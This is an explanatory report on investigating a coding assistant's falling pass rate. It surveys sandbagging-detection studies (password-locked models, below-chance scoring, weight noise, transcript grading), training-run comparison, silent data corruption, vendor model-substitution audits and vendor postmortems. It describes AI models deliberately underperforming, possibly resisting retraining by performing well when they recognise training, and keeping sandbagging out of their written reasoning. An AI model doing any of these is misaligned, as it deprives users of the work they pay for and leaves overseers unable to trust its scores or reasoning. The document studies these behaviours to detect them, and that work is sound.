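In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, exceeding those it reached with its password. The team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers did so afterwards and saw a gain of about 35 points.

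One example is enough, probably because a locked model doesn't have to learn the task. Its weights already hold both the strong and the weak behaviour, and a learned rule about when to use each. Training on a strong answer without the password only has to break that rule.

A sound model can improve for other reasons. From the demonstration, it may learn the expected answer format or pick up a way of working through problems that its instructions didn't ask for. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models rose to nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen. Keeping the best of many versions also makes every gain look somewhat larger than it is, because the best version's score is partly due to luck.

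The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to how much a model was holding back, if at all. Oak's real shortfall on the hacking exercises was 13 points, far less than the 35 that training added. The coding company's drop is ten points, the same as the gain in Baobab and the reference model, which had nothing wrong with them. If the provider trained the assistant on one good fix and the pass rate returned to 90%, that would be a useful repair but weak evidence that the model had been holding back.

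The blue team also tested whether training on one task raised scores on others, hoping that this would happen only in a model that was holding back. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. But training the reference model, which was not holding back, on code raised its score on some of the puzzles by 10 points, and Oak, which held back on only one task, showed almost no carry-over.

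Training is thus better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. The AI Security Institute's plain summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, still argues that detection matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A company that only wants its pass rate back might not care whether it had detected the underperformance or just removed it. But it would need the provider's help to train the model, and for open-ended work perhaps nobody can write the perfect demonstration.

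It's hard to say how far these results apply to a model that decides for itself to hold back. The red team trained underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak, so, rather like models with a backdoor, they didn't need to reason about whether to fail. A model that did need to might leave traces in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist retraining, for example by doing well whenever it recognises that it is in training. The results also come from only one blue team and from two models with the same original. Taylor and colleagues barred that team from comparing the suspects with the models they came from, a comparison that a company with an old copy of its system could make. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, that a detector's success on a fixed case doesn't show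 that it would catch one that adapts.

### Scores below chance

Neuropsychologists have long seen patients who may be feigning an impairment, and one way they check is with a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers will still get some right by luck, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four choices each. If it guesses, the expected number correct and the standard deviation are

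expected = 100 × 0.25 = 25

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the 25 expected from guessing. Guessing gives 12 or fewer only about once in 1,000 tests, so the score is much better explained by the model avoiding correct answers than by it not knowing them.

But the test misses most cases. A model that knows every answer and deliberately gets half of them wrong scores 50%, which looks like middling ability. On four-choice questions, it would have to get more than three quarters wrong to score below chance. People who are faking seldom score that low, and clinicians get better results by combining several tests. A coding assistant has no useful chance level, because a random program almost never passes. Chance is therefore close to 0%, and an assistant that fell from 90% to 80% would still be far above it.

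In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten choices, so chance was 10%. Cacioli used the system prompt to tell the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

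Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions. Llama did change its answers, but it favoured options in the middle of the list rather than avoiding the correct ones, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 points.

When Cacioli instead told Qwen and Phi to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. Both models can therefore find right answers and avoid them, but they don't seem to do so when told only to underperform.

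That study kept the options in a fixed order, so Llama might have been choosing E because of the content of the wrong answers that tended to appear there. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment with the options rotated. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it, although the text at every position had changed. Under the sandbagging instructions, its accuracy was 4% when the correct answer was at A and 72% when it was at E, compared with 38% under honest instructions.

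However, the main test, fixed in advance, was whether Llama would choose the same letter for the same question in more than half of cases after rotation, and it did so in only 37%. The preference is a tendency across many answers and can't be used to predict any single one. E's share was also much higher than in the first study, though the model and the questions were the same.

For the below-chance test this behaviour is awkward. A model that picks by position, regardless of content, will be right about as often as a guesser if the correct answers are evenly spread. Its score drifts down towards chance and stops there, as an ignorant model's would. Cacioli suggests measuring how evenly the answers are spread instead. If p is the share of answers at each of the ten positions, then

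evenness = −Σ (p × ln p) ÷ ln 10

This measure is 1 when a model uses all ten positions equally and 0 when it always picks the same one. Llama's score fell from 0.97 under honest instructions to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. Qwen ignored the instruction to underperform, and its score stayed at 0.97. The measure requires only the model's answers, but it has worked on only one model with one instruction. Nobody knows how often it would raise a false alarm on a model that was confused or under some other kind of pressure.

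Larger models can behave differently. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-choice questions at a stated percentage of their normal ability. At the lowest settings, both scored 1.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the below-chance test would have detected the underperformance immediately.

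The models were bad at smaller reductions. Claude still scored 98% when asked for 60% of its normal ability, and fell to 22% when asked for 40%. A mild, even decline on every kind of request doesn't look much like either result. The company's numbers would fit these results better if the assistant worked normally on eight requests in nine and failed completely on the ninth. In that case, the team could look for whatever the failing requests have in common.

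Training gives finer control over a model's score than instructions do. Gan and colleagues trained a small model on a weaker model's answers and could set its score on these questions to within about two points of a target. Compared with a genuinely weaker model of the same overall accuracy, it got more of the easy questions wrong and more of the hard ones right, and its wrong answers were more concentrated on one letter. But in a separate test of how models call software tools, a deliberately weakened model's errors closely resembled a weak model's.

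The difficulty pattern might help the coding company, which can check whether the new failures include simple bugs that the assistant used to fix without trouble. Such failures would be evidence against the product team's theory that requests have become harder, but would be consistent with the infrastructure team's theory of a fault in one server, which would affect easy and hard fixes alike.

### A test based on the motive for holding back

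If a model holds back for a reason, the reason may affect when it does so. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards.

In their version, an agent answers 50 questions about dangerous tasks and aims to collect as many points as it can. Each answer earns between 0 and 90 points, with more points for more dangerous answers. The evaluators shut the agent down if its total reaches a limit. Otherwise they release it, and it can collect points freely for some number of further rounds. The agent can answer in five ways, with average scores ranging from 2.4 to 78.4. If there are enough free rounds, its best strategy is to give up points during the test.

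The investigator sees only the scores and has to decide whether the agent is holding back or incompetent. In this model, an incompetent agent always answers in the weakest way. The investigator calculates a likelihood ratio, P(scores | incompetent) ÷ P(scores | holding back), and concludes that the agent is incompetent if the ratio is high enough. A single score of 90 can change the ratio a lot, because the strongest way of answering earns 90 points three times in four and the weakest does so once in a hundred. That score is therefore 75 times as likely from an agent answering at full strength. A score of zero is 95 times as likely from one answering in the weakest way.

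How well the test works depends on the limit. If the limit is generous, a capable agent can give strong answers at first and has to give weaker ones later, a pattern an incompetent agent would almost never produce. With a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly in simulations. With a limit of 100, which leaves room for only one answer of the most dangerous kind, a capable agent that expected 100 free rounds did best by answering weakly nearly all the time, so the test was almost useless. Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the agent how strict the limit is or how much freedom will follow.

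All of these results come from simulated agents that follow the best strategy exactly. Running the test requires knowing that strategy, and nobody could write it down for a real language model. An agent that knew about the test might also choose a different strategy.

The coding company's assistant had months of strong results before the weak ones, a pattern that suggests holding back. But the test only compares holding back with incompetence, which was never a serious explanation for an assistant that passed 90% of the time. A broken harness or a harder mix of requests would also turn a strong record into a weak one. To use the same method, the team would have to estimate how likely its results are under each of those causes and guess what the assistant might gain by failing.

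### Adding noise to the weights

In 2024 Tice and colleagues proposed a simpler way to expose a model that is holding back, which is to damage it slightly. They added small random numbers to the weights. This usually makes a sound model worse, but it can make a sandbagging model better, perhaps because the noise disrupts whatever is suppressing the right answers before it does much harm to the ability itself. The measure is

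improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak after their game. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the results varied so much from task to task that the two groups overlapped heavily. For the coding company, the first ratio would mean a rise from 80% to about 87% and the second a rise to about 83%, which would be hard to tell apart without many fixes.

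The method did much better on models that had only been *told* to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. An instruction is probably easier to disrupt than behaviour trained into the weights. Picking the best result from many noise levels also makes ratios above 1 more likely, even if the noise does nothing useful.

Gan and colleagues added noise to an ordinary model to see whether it would lower the score in a controlled way. Accuracy moved by less than two points and then collapsed, with no usable level in between. An investigator therefore has to search for a narrow range of noise that disturbs the model without wrecking it, and repeat the search for every task. This gets expensive for an agent that works on each task for an hour. Adding noise also requires the weights, which the coding company doesn't have.

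### What developers report about their own models

In the experiments so far, somebody told the model to underperform or trained it to. The safety team worries most about spontaneous underperformance, in which a model holds back without being told or trained to. *Propensities Please* describes a test that comes closer to this case. It gives the model harmless data-analysis questions but claims that they measure the ability to falsify research. The prompt adds that the model has already answered ten correctly, that any model that answers more than ten correctly will lose some of its abilities, and that it needs to score low on the current question to stay in use. The prompt doesn't order the model to fail, but it supplies both a motive and the strategy of scoring low. A model that then fails shows that it might sandbag under such conditions, but this isn't evidence that it does so in ordinary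 work.

Developers look for spontaneous cases in their own models and publish what they find in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a check of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1 produced 300 of the transcripts. The other 500 came from chemical and biological tests of a version trained without safeguards, because refusing to answer also lowers a model's score. Another model graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs that the tested model had considered sandbagging or done it.

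No transcript scored above 1 for sandbagging. One scored above 2 for strange behaviour in general because the model garbled a command to a tool and then produced gibberish, which Anthropic didn't think was deliberate. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. It also found no instances when monitoring the model's use inside the company, which is closer to the coding company's situation than a test is.

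If the grader would have recognised every case of sandbagging, finding none in 800 means the true rate in such tests is probably below about 0.4%. But the grader relied on transcripts, as the blue team did when it came to think Cedar was the one model fit to deploy. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The check is reasonably good evidence against frequent, clumsy sandbagging, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging that is rare or that the model doesn't mention in writing.

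Anthropic ran similar checks on earlier models. According to the summary page *Sandbagging*, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.6 it used another sample of 1,000. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic reasoned a model might not always mention its sandbagging but probably would sometimes. He doubts that this will stay true, and worries that it would stop being true just when the danger became serious. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may share some of its blind spots.

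A vendor can also make its model underperform on purpose. In June 2026, the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described new measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced language models. According to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic soon revised the policy to send such requests to one of its Opus models instead.

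The vendor made this decision, not the model, as with the lowered reasoning default in Anthropic's coding tool. But under the first version of the policy, a customer would have seen a pattern much like Oak's, with normal work on most requests and unexplained weakness on one kind. If the coding company's programmers had started building software to train language models that month, the safety team might have mistaken the result for sandbagging. Reading the system card would have helped more than any of the ten methods in the auditing game.

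Even without the weights, the coding company can search the failing requests, and any written reasoning the provider supplies, for a note that might give the model a reason to fail. It can then delete the note and rerun the same requests several times each. If the pass rate recovers, the note was affecting the answers, though a long and confusing note could also lower the pass rate of a model that was trying its best.

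## Comparing the suspect system with a trusted copy

Deleting a suspicious note or training on one good example tests a cause that someone already suspects. An investigator without a likely cause in mind can give the same inputs to the system and a trusted reference copy, then look for where their results first differ. Engineers who control the machines can compare the computation step by step, but a customer who rents a model can compare only its answers, or sometimes the probabilities behind them, and learns much less.

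### Matching two runs bit for bit

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares two runs of the software that trains a large model. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had used the tool in production for eight months by the time of the paper.

Two runs can agree at three levels. They agree in behaviour if their overall results, such as accuracy, are about the same, although the computation inside may already have gone wrong. They agree numerically if their intermediate results differ by less than some tolerance. No single tolerance suits every step, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one place and a sign of a serious bug in another. They agree bitwise if every bit of every intermediate result is the same, so no tolerance is needed.

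OpGuard removes most of the harmless variation between runs before it compares their results. Without this step, two sound runs of a computation spread over hundreds of chips can differ slightly and fail to match bit for bit, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

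| Source of variation | Does OpGuard fix it? | What a remaining difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws and the order of training examples | Yes | The data or settings differ |
| Which version of a library routine runs | Yes | A version or setting differs, or the library has a bug |
| The order in which chips combine partial sums | Yes | A chip may be faulty |
| The timing of parallel tasks in custom code | No | The code has a bug |

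The comparison leaves task timing uncontrolled because correct code should give the same result whichever task finishes first. This strict standard can flag routines that may be harmless, such as one that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but it exposes hidden timing bugs.

Saving every intermediate result would make training about 3,000 times slower. OpGuard instead computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each main operation. It combines the numbers using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. For example, the XOR of 0110 and 0011 is 0101, but if one bit flips and 0110 becomes 0111, the result changes to 0100. The numbers can be combined in any order, which helps when two runs divide the same numbers among their chips differently.

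After the runs, OpGuard matches their operations by name, size and order, skipping any that only one run recorded. It checks the matched operations in order until it finds a pair whose fingerprints differ, then compares the full numbers there to confirm the mismatch. The matched operations before that point agree exactly. Checking every operation nearly doubles the training time. The usual mode skips some trusted operations and adds 25% to 44%.

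### A tiny fault that cost five days

A ByteDance training run on about a thousand chips set off an alarm after more than 3,000 steps because the size of its updates looked wrong. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, switching settings and swapping routines, but made no progress.

The fault was in a routine that updates the table where a model looks up the numbers for each token. The routine had a race condition, so its result depended on which of several parallel tasks finished first. For certain rare patterns of tokens, it corrupted a few rows of the table. At step 3,081, where the faulty run first departed from a good one, the training loss differed by 0.00001 on a value above 4. The next step read the damaged rows and spread the error. By the time the damage was visible, most of the chips held wrong numbers, and the engineers were searching in the wrong place.

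The same fault came back in a later run, at around step 1,535, and the engineers used OpGuard to trace it in about 15 minutes. The early version they used did not cover the faulty routine, so it flagged the next operation, which read the damaged table. A small test then confirmed the source. The bug had been in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, for seven years.

### The record at ByteDance

Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard helped diagnose all 20 production failures that engineers brought to it. In the 11 cases where the engineers kept reliable logs, finding the cause took four hours to 14 days by hand and 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard.

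OpGuard probably saves less time than those figures suggest. The manual time starts when somebody opens a ticket, but the OpGuard time is only the engineers' estimate of how long they spent looking at its display and confirming the fault. It leaves out the time to rerun the training. OpGuard still found faults that experts had failed to find in days of work. It also located the first mismatch in 8 of 10 bugs from public projects, including four that had gone unsolved for a long time.

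False alarms seem manageable. On a new model or type of hardware, engineers usually find 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as unused padding, and dismiss each in two or three minutes. After they filtered these out, OpGuard raised no false alarms in the 20 cases.

How precisely the comparison locates a fault depends on the preparation. When the researchers left the harmless variation in place and allowed a tolerance of 0.001, OpGuard pinpointed only 7 of the 20 faults. With 40 checks placed by hand instead of full coverage, it pinpointed 2 of the 20. Recording can also hide a fault by preventing it from occurring. When one version made the chips wait for each other while it took measurements, four of the faults stopped occurring.

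### What a mismatch proves

A confirmed mismatch proves that the computation differs at that operation, but it doesn't show why or who caused it. One of the ByteDance cases came from a forgotten setting. In another, the two runs added partial sums in different orders because their networks were laid out differently. A race condition that a programmer wrote to ruin a model would leave the same evidence as one written by mistake.

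A match can also narrow the search. Suppose the provider of the coding assistant replays some failing requests on trusted servers, with the same weights and prompts, and every intermediate result agrees with the suspect servers. This is evidence against the infrastructure team's theory of a fault in one server, at least for those requests. But the results would also match if the weights were poisoned, if the model was holding back, or if both copies shared a bug that produces the same wrong number every time.

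The provider could instead use last month's weights in the reference copy. The two runs would then diverge almost immediately, and the bitwise comparison would show only that the weights had changed. To learn whether the change did harm, the provider would have to go back to comparing behaviour.

### Silent data corruption

OpGuard was built to find software bugs, but it also found chips that silently compute wrong numbers. This silent data corruption usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). A chip can therefore pass a health check and still corrupt data later the same day.

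Zhou and colleagues count more than 21 cases of silent data corruption at ByteDance, and describe 21 faulty machines that had all passed their manufacturers' checks. If the monitoring ran for the full eight months, ByteDance found roughly one faulty machine every 12 days. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of machines checked. The monitoring mode adds about 1% to the running time because it checks only the points where chips exchange data.

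In one of the 20 production cases, a single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong part of a model. The visible symptom was an error about mismatched sizes, which appeared about 30 operations later and seemed unrelated. Engineers had needed 14 days to find the cause by hand.

Many such errors do little harm. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) planted intermittent faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults acted like harmless numerical noise, while others caused brief spikes in the loss or pushed the weights permanently off course. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious was an effective remedy.

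The location of a fault also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found lasting damage when errors occurred in the calculation that decides which earlier words a model attends to. The paper's protections, which include repeating that calculation, increased the running time of two small models by 1.65% to 6.76%.

Corruption during training can outlast the faulty chip, because the wrong numbers become part of the weights. Once the model is in use, a faulty chip spoils only the answers it helps to compute. If the coding assistant runs on 20 servers with equal traffic and every fix from one of them fails, the pass rate falls from 90% to 85.5%. One bad server therefore can't explain the whole drop to 80%, though it could explain almost half of it. (An attacker can also induce memory errors on purpose, so even a confirmed hardware error doesn't quite rule out sabotage.)

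### From training to a model in use

Bitwise comparison suits training because the inputs come from a fixed dataset and the same operations repeat millions of times. But a model in use handles unpredictable requests, which servers process in batches. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the other requests in a batch can slightly change the numbers computed for one customer, and that successive requests may go to different types of chip.

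Small differences grow quickly in generated text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two models. Each system was set to pick the most probable token every time, but the outputs never matched exactly.

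A provider can avoid part of this problem by replaying the recorded answer along with the request. Both copies then process the same text up to each token, and engineers compare the probabilities each copy computes for the next one. The provider would also have to record the settings and either reproduce the batches or use routines whose results don't depend on batching. ByteDance has run OpGuard on the part of training where a model generates its own answers, and OpGuard covered 95% of the low-level operations in that part. This is encouraging, but a public service with thousands of customers is a quite different setting.

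A replay can also miss a hardware fault if it doesn't include the faulty machine. One failure at ByteDance occurred in a run on 1,024 machines and disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them. To test a suspect server, the provider has to replay the requests on that server.

The coding company can at least compare the old and new releases of its harness exactly. It can feed recorded requests and model answers through both and check whether they send identical prompts, apart from details such as the date. An unintended difference would give the infrastructure team a definite place to look, without any statistics.

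### Testing a vendor's model from outside

A customer who suspects the model itself can compare samples of its answers with samples from a trusted source, such as a private copy of the model, if the weights are public, or answers saved from the same service before the trouble started.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and used the count as a measure of similarity:

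distance = (average similarity among reference answers) + (average similarity among vendor answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, but a reference answer and a vendor answer agree at only 15. The distance between the sources is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15), or 10. If both sources serve the same model, the distance should be near zero. A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

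With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial access points for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

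The test works badly when a vendor switches models only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full model with answers from a compressed version, and when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest vendor can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

### Watching for small changes

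Running a test like this every hour would cost about $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that would cost 14 cents a year. It sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these values fluctuate, the method averages them over repeated requests and measures how far the averages have moved. In experiments, it often detected even a single step of further training.

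Its overall score was 0.915, against 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. But only 23% of the access points on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied the probabilities the method needs. The method can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, if the coding assistant's provider had made long answers stop earlier, its fixes would break off halfway, but the first token could still be the same.

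Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar results from text alone. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, then ask for answers at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The odds between two tokens are

odds = e^(difference in score ÷ temperature)

When two tokens are tied, the customer sees each equally often. At a temperature of 1, a score difference of 0.01 changes the odds from even to only about 1.01 to 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the same difference changes them to about 22,000 to 1, so a tiny change in the model makes the customer see one of the two tokens almost every time.

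Three answers to a tied prompt will be identical by chance a quarter of the time, making the tie appear lost. The chance of this happening on all five of five such prompts is about 1 in 1,000. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial access points daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

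*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also uses a small fixed set of prompts, but it adds up the evidence so that a customer can stop and check at any time. This is similar to the gambler's bets used earlier to monitor a failure rate.

### Honest vendors also differ

A vendor can serve exactly the advertised model and still fail a comparison because it has chosen a different temperature, added a standing instruction or discouraged repeated words. Anyone who treats every difference as fraud will accuse honest vendors.

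Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. Their auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. For each answer, the auditor calculates how surprising every token is to that model, subtracts the surprise the model would expect on average, and adds up the results:

z = total excess surprise ÷ its standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which these scores centre on zero across the batch, to account for changes that affect every answer. Answers from a different model should still stand out individually, so the test counts those with z above 3. To set a limit on that count, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and used the highest limit that any of them needed.

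When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one chip. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, caught none of the main substitutes when given the same allowance for honest settings.

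The test still missed one substitute almost completely when answers were long: the previous release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. It also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the type of request, although that service openly states that it adds its own system prompt. The researchers had put such services in a separate category from ordinary honest ones. The service's customers may well care about the added prompt, but adding a prompt isn't substituting a model.

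It can be hard to tell a new model from a new setting. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort was very different. A change like the lower reasoning default in Anthropic's coding tool might therefore look like a substitution, even though the weights were the same.

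| Method | What the customer needs | Answers per test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reference answers | 250 | Detects a typical change 77% of the time | Under $1 per audit |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Token probabilities and an earlier baseline | 10 | Score of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Text and an earlier baseline | 15 | Score of 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
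| Mei and colleagues | A copy of the claimed model | 200 | Catches 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |

The detection figures aren't directly comparable, because each study planted different changes. The yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

The coding company will probably struggle to get a baseline. It probably can't run a private copy of its rented model, and answers saved after the drop don't show how the model behaved before it. The vendor's labels may not be an adequate substitute. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent 69,600 identical requests to OpenAI models over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. Four of the six model names carried a date and were supposed to stay fixed,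 yet each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A customer who treated every new code as a new model would therefore raise alarms constantly.

Passing an audit doesn't prove that the vendor serves the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the questions in the audit. A vendor who knows those questions can tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Only the vendor's own records or hardware can prove which version answered a request.

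### A change is not yet a decline

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. Their results support well their conclusion that the behaviour of a service can change substantially in a short time.

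The fall does not establish that GPT-4 had become less able. Critics objected that the study confused a change in format with a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 responding less to prompts that ask it to reason step by step. A model that has stopped writing out its working may still solve the problem if a different prompt gets it to show its working again.

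The same confusion can arise with code. Suppose a new version of the coding assistant puts formatting marks around each program, and the company's tests try to run the whole answer. Every fix would then fail the tests, even if the code inside were perfect. That is a real failure for the company's customers, but the company can correct it by stripping the marks in the test harness, without looking for poisoning or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

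Outside audits have the same difficulty, because most of them measure difference rather than quality. The distance that Gao and colleagues measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a coding test. One change in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* altered only the text attached to the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves, and was probably superficial. The only change that Chauvin and colleagues could match directly to a vendor's public log replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one, which some customers may have found better.

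A real substitution can also have very little effect on performance. Cai and colleagues found that a compressed version of one large Llama model scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. A customer may object to paying full price for the compressed version, but the substitution wouldn't explain a ten-point drop on similar work.

If the vendor still offers the older version, the coding company can measure the decline by running the same recorded requests on both. Suppose the old version passes 450 of 500 and the new one passes 400, with 70 requests that only the old version passes and 20 that only the new one passes. If the two were equally good, those 90 disagreements should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 70 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The company should then read the 70 failures before blaming the model, since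 a few formatting marks could account for all of them.

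## Three investigations that found bugs and product changes

Customers who rent a model usually depend on its vendor to find out why it got worse. Anthropic has twice published a detailed postmortem (an account of an incident, its causes and its repair) after programmers complained of a decline, and OpenAI has done so once. Unlike researchers who plant a fault themselves, the engineers in these cases didn't know the cause at the start. They took weeks and mostly found their own bugs and product decisions.

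### Claude, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first found these complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three bugs that overlapped in time.

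The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users could have problems repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

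A fault like this is hard to see in an average. If the coding company's fixes had been misrouted at the 0.8% rate, and every misrouted fix had failed, its pass rate would have dropped from 90% to 89.3%. Even at 16%, the overall pass rate would have dropped to 80% only if the pass rate for misrouted fixes had been as low as about 28%.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code in the answers. According to InfoQ, the fault affected two Opus models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

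The third was the hardest to diagnose. Before choosing a token, Anthropic's serving software narrowed the options to the few most probable ones, using a fast approximate method. On TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. A workaround from the previous December had been hiding the bug. In late August, engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and Claude Haiku 3.5 then gave some bad answers for almost two weeks.

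The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A bitwise comparison might have located it sooner if the replay had used the right batch sizes. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which it found slowed the servers less than it once had.

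Anthropic explained the problems publicly in stages. When it announced two bugs on 9 September, it had already reported others that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status*. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 that day. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the bugs. Each announcement was probably accurate, but a customer who read only an early one would have had an incomplete explanation.

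### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it tries changes on a small group of users first. These checks missed what users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). For example, a coding agent that writes a garbled line may run the program, see it crash and fix the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program then records a pass, even though a user watching the agent work would have seen the mistake.

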